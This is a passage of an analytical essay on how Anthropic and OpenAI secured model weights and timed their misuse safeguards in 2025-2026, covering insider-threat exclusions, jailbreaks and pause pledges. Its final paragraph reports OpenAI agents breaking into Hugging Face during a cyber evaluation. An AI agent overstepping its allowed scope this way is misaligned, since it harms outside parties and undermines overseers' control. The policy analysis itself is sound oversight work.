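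Anthropic hires outside specialists to attack its systems, but published no results from these tests in its ASL-3 report. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some controls evidently had gaps at launch. Gaps are normal in a large company, but an outsider cannot tell whether these were trivial or would have let someone reach the weights.

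### The insider clause

Anthropic changed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the insider threats it covered. The new version excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, even those with no connection to a state.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because the definition depends on access, not skill. It covers any insider who has continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The main text lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but a footnote excludes those best placed to steal a model.

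Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It explained that the novice threshold concerns large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

Critics doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not said how many employees it covered or what counted as a system that processes weights, and in an AI company the change could cover much of the technical staff. The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 0.5% with 50 people and 9.5% with 1,000.

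They also pointed out that outside criminals often take over an insider's account. If Anthropic's defences can't stop an employee with access, they may not stop a criminal group that has that employee's password and laptop, even though criminal groups remain in scope. Two-person approval helps against both, so the new clause did not remove every protection against insiders, but it did reduce what Anthropic has to demonstrate.

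The UK's AI Security Institute later found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which partly supports Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks. But Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, whereas it can't recall a stolen copy of the model. Although there are few possible thieves, any one of them could supply any number of users by publishing the weights. The argument is strongest if the thief keeps the model secret, as a competitor probably would.

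The timing also led critics to ask whether Anthropic's security had fallen short of the old wording, since the company needed ASL-3 security as soon as it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. They acknowledged other explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. The policy also allows interim measures when the full protections aren't ready. Anthropic has publicly explained only why it considered the exclusion justified, and whether it complied with the old wording remains open.

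Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's changelog and on its public page of policy updates, with a marked-up copy. However, its report on activating ASL-3 lists sophisticated insiders as out of scope without mentioning that this change was only a week old. On launch day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company should flag important changes more clearly. The article was criticizing a different revision, which had dropped a promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, and pointed to its "defined process" for changes, which includes board approval.

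That is a better answer to the charge of carelessness than to the objection about insiders, because a board can follow the right procedure and still approve a weaker standard. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic promised to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". It evidently still thought such insiders were worth defending against, although its policy no longer required this.

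### Who counts as an insider at a cloud company

The definition mattered in a later dispute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres and also develop their own models. Anthropic promises protection from corporate espionage teams, so critics asked what would happen if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered staff to copy the weights. Those staff could get physical access to the machines. The critics thought such a theft unlikely, but argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand it.

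Anthropic publicly requires partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders. Its staff replied to the critics that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, and that the May change had put this threat out of scope. In their interpretation, an "insider" can be someone at a partner company with authorised access. Most readers would probably take the word to mean Anthropic's own employees, as the policy's list of attackers suggests. One member of staff agreed to press for clearer wording.

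The two sides also disagreed about how hard the theft would be. Defenders of the cloud companies noted that on some modern servers, even the provider's own engineers cannot read a customer's data. The critics answered that a capable team with unlimited physical access could probably defeat such protections. Neither side could point to a public test of Anthropic's systems.

### What OpenAI disclosed

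OpenAI's framework also requires stronger security for a model with High capability. The ChatGPT Agent system card covers this security in two short paragraphs. It lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound data, monitoring, and detection tools built specifically to catch theft of "high-risk model weights". OpenAI also has internal teams that respond to attacks, study likely attackers and manage insider risk.

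These measures are similar to those Anthropic describes, but OpenAI gives much less detail. It does not identify the attackers it expects to stop, explain how anyone gains access to the weights, or cite an outside audit of these controls. It concludes that its safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimise the risk, without stating separately that its security meets the High standard. Its discussion of the risks that remain after launch covers jailbreaks, unclear policy boundaries and trusted access, but not theft.

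Reviewers could therefore confirm little more than that OpenAI had named sensible types of control. For the output safeguards, OpenAI published test scores and reports from outside testers who tried to break them, which let readers find weaknesses for themselves, but it published nothing comparable for security. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed description would help a thief, but OpenAI could have named the kinds of attackers its security was meant to stop, as Anthropic did, without revealing much that a thief could use.

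### RAND's levels as a yardstick

A 2024 RAND report provides a common scale for security, from SL1 to SL5, based on the strength of the attackers each level should stop. Google DeepMind recommends roughly SL2 for its novice threshold. Anthropic's policy cites the RAND report as guidance to follow "where appropriate" but does not assign a RAND level to ASL-3, and OpenAI does not give one for ChatGPT Agent. One critic estimated that Anthropic's promise about corporate espionage teams, taken literally, would require about SL4. If that estimate is right, Anthropic and Google chose very different levels of security for similar biological dangers.

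According to Blockchain News, Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5, the top of the scale, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. ASL-3 requires far less, but SL5 matters for later models whose thresholds require protection against states.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible" overall, but it was judging its own work against a standard it had narrowed in May 2025. In April 2026 it gave its outside trust the power to request external reviews of its Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its released models, and to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Such a review could examine weight security more independently than the audits Anthropic described in 2025, but Anthropic does not say in its summary of the change whether reviewers would test the controls themselves.

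## Whether the safeguards came before the capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI both said that their safeguards would be ready in time. Anthropic wrote that deciding early on ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 let it refine the protections "before we needed them". In June 2025, OpenAI promised not to release a model with High capability until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Whether they succeeded depends on what the safeguards were supposed to come before. It could be any of these:

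- the developer's declaration that a model might be over the threshold
- the public release of that model
- the release of any of the developer's own models with similar abilities
- the moment when anyone at all, including a competitor, offered such abilities

The last two are harder to achieve. They also matter more for safety, because someone looking for dangerous help cares about what a model can do, not how its developer has classified it.

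### The releases in order

The table lists the main reasoning models released from January to August 2025 and the protections their developers said were running on release day.

| Release | Model | Classification | Protections on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | o3-mini (OpenAI) | Medium for CBRN | Safety training; no High safeguards required |
| February | Deep research (OpenAI) | Medium, "on the cusp" of High | Safety training; no High safeguards required |
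| February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | ASL-2 | Refusal training; security against opportunistic theft |
| Late March | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None published at release | None documented at release |
| 16 April | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Below High, still "on the cusp" | Refusal training; a monitor that could block answers; human monitoring |
| 22 May | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-3, provisional | Refusal training; classifiers for biological weapons; jailbreak detection; over 100 security controls |
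| 22 May | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | ASL-2 | Refusal training; security against opportunistic theft |
| 9 July | Grok 4 (xAI) | No biological threshold in its policy | None documented until 20 August |
| 17 July | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | High, precautionary | Refusal training; two-tier monitor on all traffic; account bans; security controls |
| 1 August | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Alert threshold reached | Blocking of dangerous answers; rate limits; misuse review |
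| August | gpt-oss (OpenAI, open weights) | Below High | Data filtering; refusal training |
| August | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | ASL-3, precautionary | ASL-3 protections |
| 7 August | gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI) | High, precautionary | The Agent's monitors and bans; new controls on API customers |

Some developers published their safety evidence only after releasing their models. In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a safety report with every major model that went beyond the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no report on 9 April, about two weeks after its release. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". OpenAI had published its deep research system card weeks after launching the product, so the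 public learned that the company's models were "on the cusp" of helping novices only after one of them was on sale.

A late report doesn't mean that the safeguards were late. It does mean that nobody outside the company could check on release day.

### Before the declaration and the release

Anthropic declared Opus 4 and released it on the same day, with ASL-3 protections that it had begun preparing months earlier.

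By June, before its first declaration, OpenAI had put "initial versions" of its safeguards on o3 and other then-current models. It used that experience to improve the automated systems and fix problems in its human review process. OpenAI introduced the full set with ChatGPT Agent, on the same day it declared Agent High.

Both companies therefore protected their declared models from the first day, as their policies required. The protection had gaps, because both companies' classifiers covered only biology and OpenAI released GPT-5 with one known jailbreak unfixed.

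However, a company that also decides when to make the declaration can always pass this test by waiting until the safeguards are ready and then declaring the next model. Checking whether the safeguards were in time therefore requires looking at the models that came before the declared ones.

### The 92 days between o3 and ChatGPT Agent

The timing is harder to judge for OpenAI, which released o3 on 16 April and ChatGPT Agent on 17 July. If o3 already had the abilities that led OpenAI to apply its High safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, those safeguards came 92 days late.

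The Agent and o3 performed similarly on most tests of dangerous capabilities. In biology, the Agent clearly beat o3 only on OpenAI's protocol questions. OpenAI also found the two models comparable in computer security skills and saw no improvement on tasks related to automating AI research. Critics added that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave novices no meaningful help.

OpenAI could answer that browsing and the ability to act made the Agent more dangerous. This has some support from SecureBio's tests, in which the Agent was more accurate than o3 at identifying the most practical routes to serious harm.

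But most of the Agent's tools already existed. According to the o3 system card, o3 could browse the web, run code and analyse images when OpenAI released it. Deep research had used an early version of o3 for long searches since February. OpenAI had also built a version of Operator, its product for using websites, on o3. The Agent combined these abilities and added connections to outside data, such as a user's files, and a terminal with limited network access.

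The combination may still have mattered, since moving work between three products takes time and leads to mistakes, but the published evidence can't show how much. SecureBio's clearest numerical result compared the Agent with o3 on questions that required extensive literature searches. OpenAI had designed deep research for this kind of work, but OpenAI's card gives no score for it on those questions. The ability that seemed new in July may therefore have been available since February. Browsing also can't explain why OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in August, even though SecureBio found it about as capable as o3.

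o3 already had an early version of the biological monitor, backed by human monitoring. In OpenAI's test of long written answers about biological threats, the release versions of o3 and o4-mini consistently refused every question about operational planning.

But o3's protection was weaker than the Agent's. OpenAI later tested both models, without their monitors, on the same two sets of dangerous prompts. According to the GPT-5 system card, o3 answered unsafely 10.1% of the time on prompts resembling real traffic, compared with 3.1% for the Agent. On harder prompts from expert red-teamers, the rates were 17.1% and 12.1%. The monitor on o3 therefore had more unsafe answers to catch, and OpenAI has not published a test comparing the April and July monitors on the same material.

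OpenAI had classified o3 as below High, so its case for releasing the model did not depend on the monitor either. On this account, early safeguards came before the Agent, but the High safeguards did not come before o3.

OpenAI's remaining answer is that the threshold is a matter of judgement, because helpfulness to novices increases gradually and any line will separate two nearly identical models. That is true, and it would be unfair to call the April decision wrong only because the next model fell on the other side.

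OpenAI did not apply the same judgement throughout. In August it treated gpt-5-thinking as High mainly to prepare for more capable versions, a reason that applied equally well to o3 in April. The safeguards were 92 days late by the standard OpenAI used in August, but on time by the one it used in April.

The delay probably did limited damage, because Active Site's laboratory trial found that models without classifiers gave novices no clear benefit. The trial could have missed a moderate benefit, however, and OpenAI did not have its result in April, so the result can't have been the reason for the decision.

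### Whether older models received the new protections

The release of ChatGPT Agent did not necessarily end the gap. If the Agent refused a request, the user could try o3 instead, unless OpenAI had strengthened o3's safeguards too.

OpenAI's published descriptions leave it unclear whether o3 received the later safeguards. In June, OpenAI wrote that it had monitors on every product that used its frontier models, so o3 may have benefited as the monitors improved. In August, OpenAI's list of the models whose traffic its two-tier system covered included gpt-5-thinking and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini, but not o3. OpenAI's High decision concerned only gpt-5-thinking, so it was evidently willing to protect a model it had not declared High. This makes o3's absence from the list more noticeable.

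The difference was probably largest for API customers. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that lets developers tell their end users apart. If OpenAI detects someone seeking dangerous biological information, it can hold back answers until its monitor has checked them, or block that person from then on. It may also require developers to provide identity or payment details. OpenAI had offered o3 through the API since April, before the identifier existed, and described these rules only for the GPT-5 models.

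OpenAI presented gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. The o3 system card now carries a notice that o3 is no longer in production, and retiring the model closed any remaining gap between its capabilities and its safeguards.

### The same question for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic also released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, without the stronger protections, about three months before Opus 4. The interval between o3 and ChatGPT Agent was nearly the same.

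The evidence that the earlier model was less dangerous is better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. In Anthropic's small planning trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced less uplift than Claude Opus 4 (1.53× against 2.53×), and outside red-teamers also noticed a difference. OpenAI had no uplift trial that compared o3 with ChatGPT Agent.

Anthropic's safeguards probably came before any Claude model had abilities like those of Opus 4, but the tests were too imprecise to be sure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result on the long virology test was inconclusive.

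Anthropic did not extend ASL-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it announced the new protections, because it had concluded that the model did not need them. It added the classifiers to later Sonnet models, including Sonnet 4.5.

### What other companies already offered

Neither company had its safeguards in place before comparable abilities were available elsewhere. OpenAI's o3 came out 36 days before Anthropic's Opus 4. No full comparison of the two models exists, but SecureBio scored o3 without refusal training at 0.830 on a long virology design task. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on a similar SecureBio task, which may not have been the same test. Anyone blocked by Opus 4's classifiers in May could therefore use o3, which had roughly similar ability and lighter protection.

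Grok 4 created a larger gap in July. The table shows SecureBio's results, taken from the GPT-5 system card, for the ordinary versions of Grok 4 and OpenAI's two models.

| Test | Grok 4 | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 45.8% ± 2.8 | 44.8% ± 3.3 | 46.0% ± 1.8 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 51.4% ± 2.2 | 58.3% ± 2.1 | 53.7% ± 3.2 |
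| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 51.7% ± 1.7 | 49.2% ± 2.1 | 48.0% ± 1.3 |
| World-Class Biology | 37.4% ± 4.1 | 44.1% ± 3.3 | 47.6% ± 2.9 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across ten runs. Grok 4 was about level with the other two on virology, ahead on molecular biology and behind on the questions that need rare expertise. SecureBio's virology score for it is much lower than the 60% and 71% that xAI reported, perhaps because the test conditions differed. Even on SecureBio's lower figures, a model close to one that OpenAI treated as High was on sale for six weeks before xAI documented any biological filters for it. By August, open-weight models were also within a few points of o3 on some tests, and their developers could not add such filters.

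One company's safeguards could achieve only so much, because a person looking for dangerous help needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly protected. Anthropic's classifiers reduced the risk from Claude, but they could not reduce the risk from o3 or Grok 4. Such safeguards are more valuable when the protected model is much more capable than the others, or when competitors adopt similar ones. OpenAI and Google both released models with stronger protections within three months of Anthropic, although the published record does not show whether Anthropic's decision influenced them.

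### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". According to Obsolete, this meant that before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, it was supposed to have both the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was approaching that level. That way, it would not have to work out its next precautions when it might already need them.

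When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy did not publicly define the ASL-4 safeguards. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Since a revision in October 2024, the levels had referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had to define future levels in advance. After Obsolete published its article, Anthropic added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the detailed warning-sign tests were still missing.

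Anthropic's answer covers part of the original promise. Its policy described the CBRN-4 threshold, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against that threshold before release, so in practice it had some warning signs. But it had not published what it would do if a model failed those tests. Without a written standard, an outsider can't check whether the next set of safeguards is on schedule, or whether Anthropic has loosened the standard as the date approaches.

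One reader of the article asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it had treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without finding that it was one. On that reading, a company that always acts as a precaution and never confirms that a model has crossed a threshold would never have to define the next level. But the promise was meant to prepare for more dangerous models, and that preparation was needed just as much whether the ASL-3 decision was provisional or final.

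### Anthropic's 2026 policy revision

In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to put safeguards first. Earlier versions had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

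The 2025 policy already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The new rule removes the commitment to pause whenever the race is close, even if the rival has behaved responsibly.

The change would have mattered in May 2025. OpenAI had released o3 a month before Opus 4, so Anthropic would have had difficulty claiming a significant lead. If the ASL-3 protections had not been ready, the old policy would have called for a delay, while the new one might have let Anthropic continue.

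A serious argument for the revision is that if one careful company stops and its competitors don't, the world gets similar models a little later from companies with weaker protections. But several companies can make this argument at once, each pointing to the others, and then none has a firm commitment to wait.

In practice, Anthropic has continued to release its models with biological safeguards. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, five months after the revision. The safeguards have become cheaper and affect few ordinary users, so Anthropic has little reason to drop them. A new threshold whose safeguards did not yet exist would be a harder test of this practice.

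### OpenAI's cyber declarations

OpenAI faced the same question in computer security in 2026. In summer 2025, it had rated both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 below High in that field. ChatGPT Agent could not complete either of two simulated network attacks unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cyber capability as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). A month later it extended the safeguards for that level to GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model to have them, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, a third-party summary. The sequence resembles the one from ChatGPT Agent to GPT-5, in which OpenAI also made a precautionary declaration for a specialised product and soon applied the safeguards to its main model.

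On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

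OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. It kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), and the public version refuses advanced requests. OpenAI had warned the public 27 days before the release and held back both training and access. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI made its declaration on launch day, and the system card described no comparable pause.

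However, foresight was only part of the reason for the pauses. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. The attack did not require a public release. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, so safeguards that start on release day can be in time as long as nobody steals the weights. But an AI agent with strong cyber skills can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so the safeguards have to be working before the tests begin.
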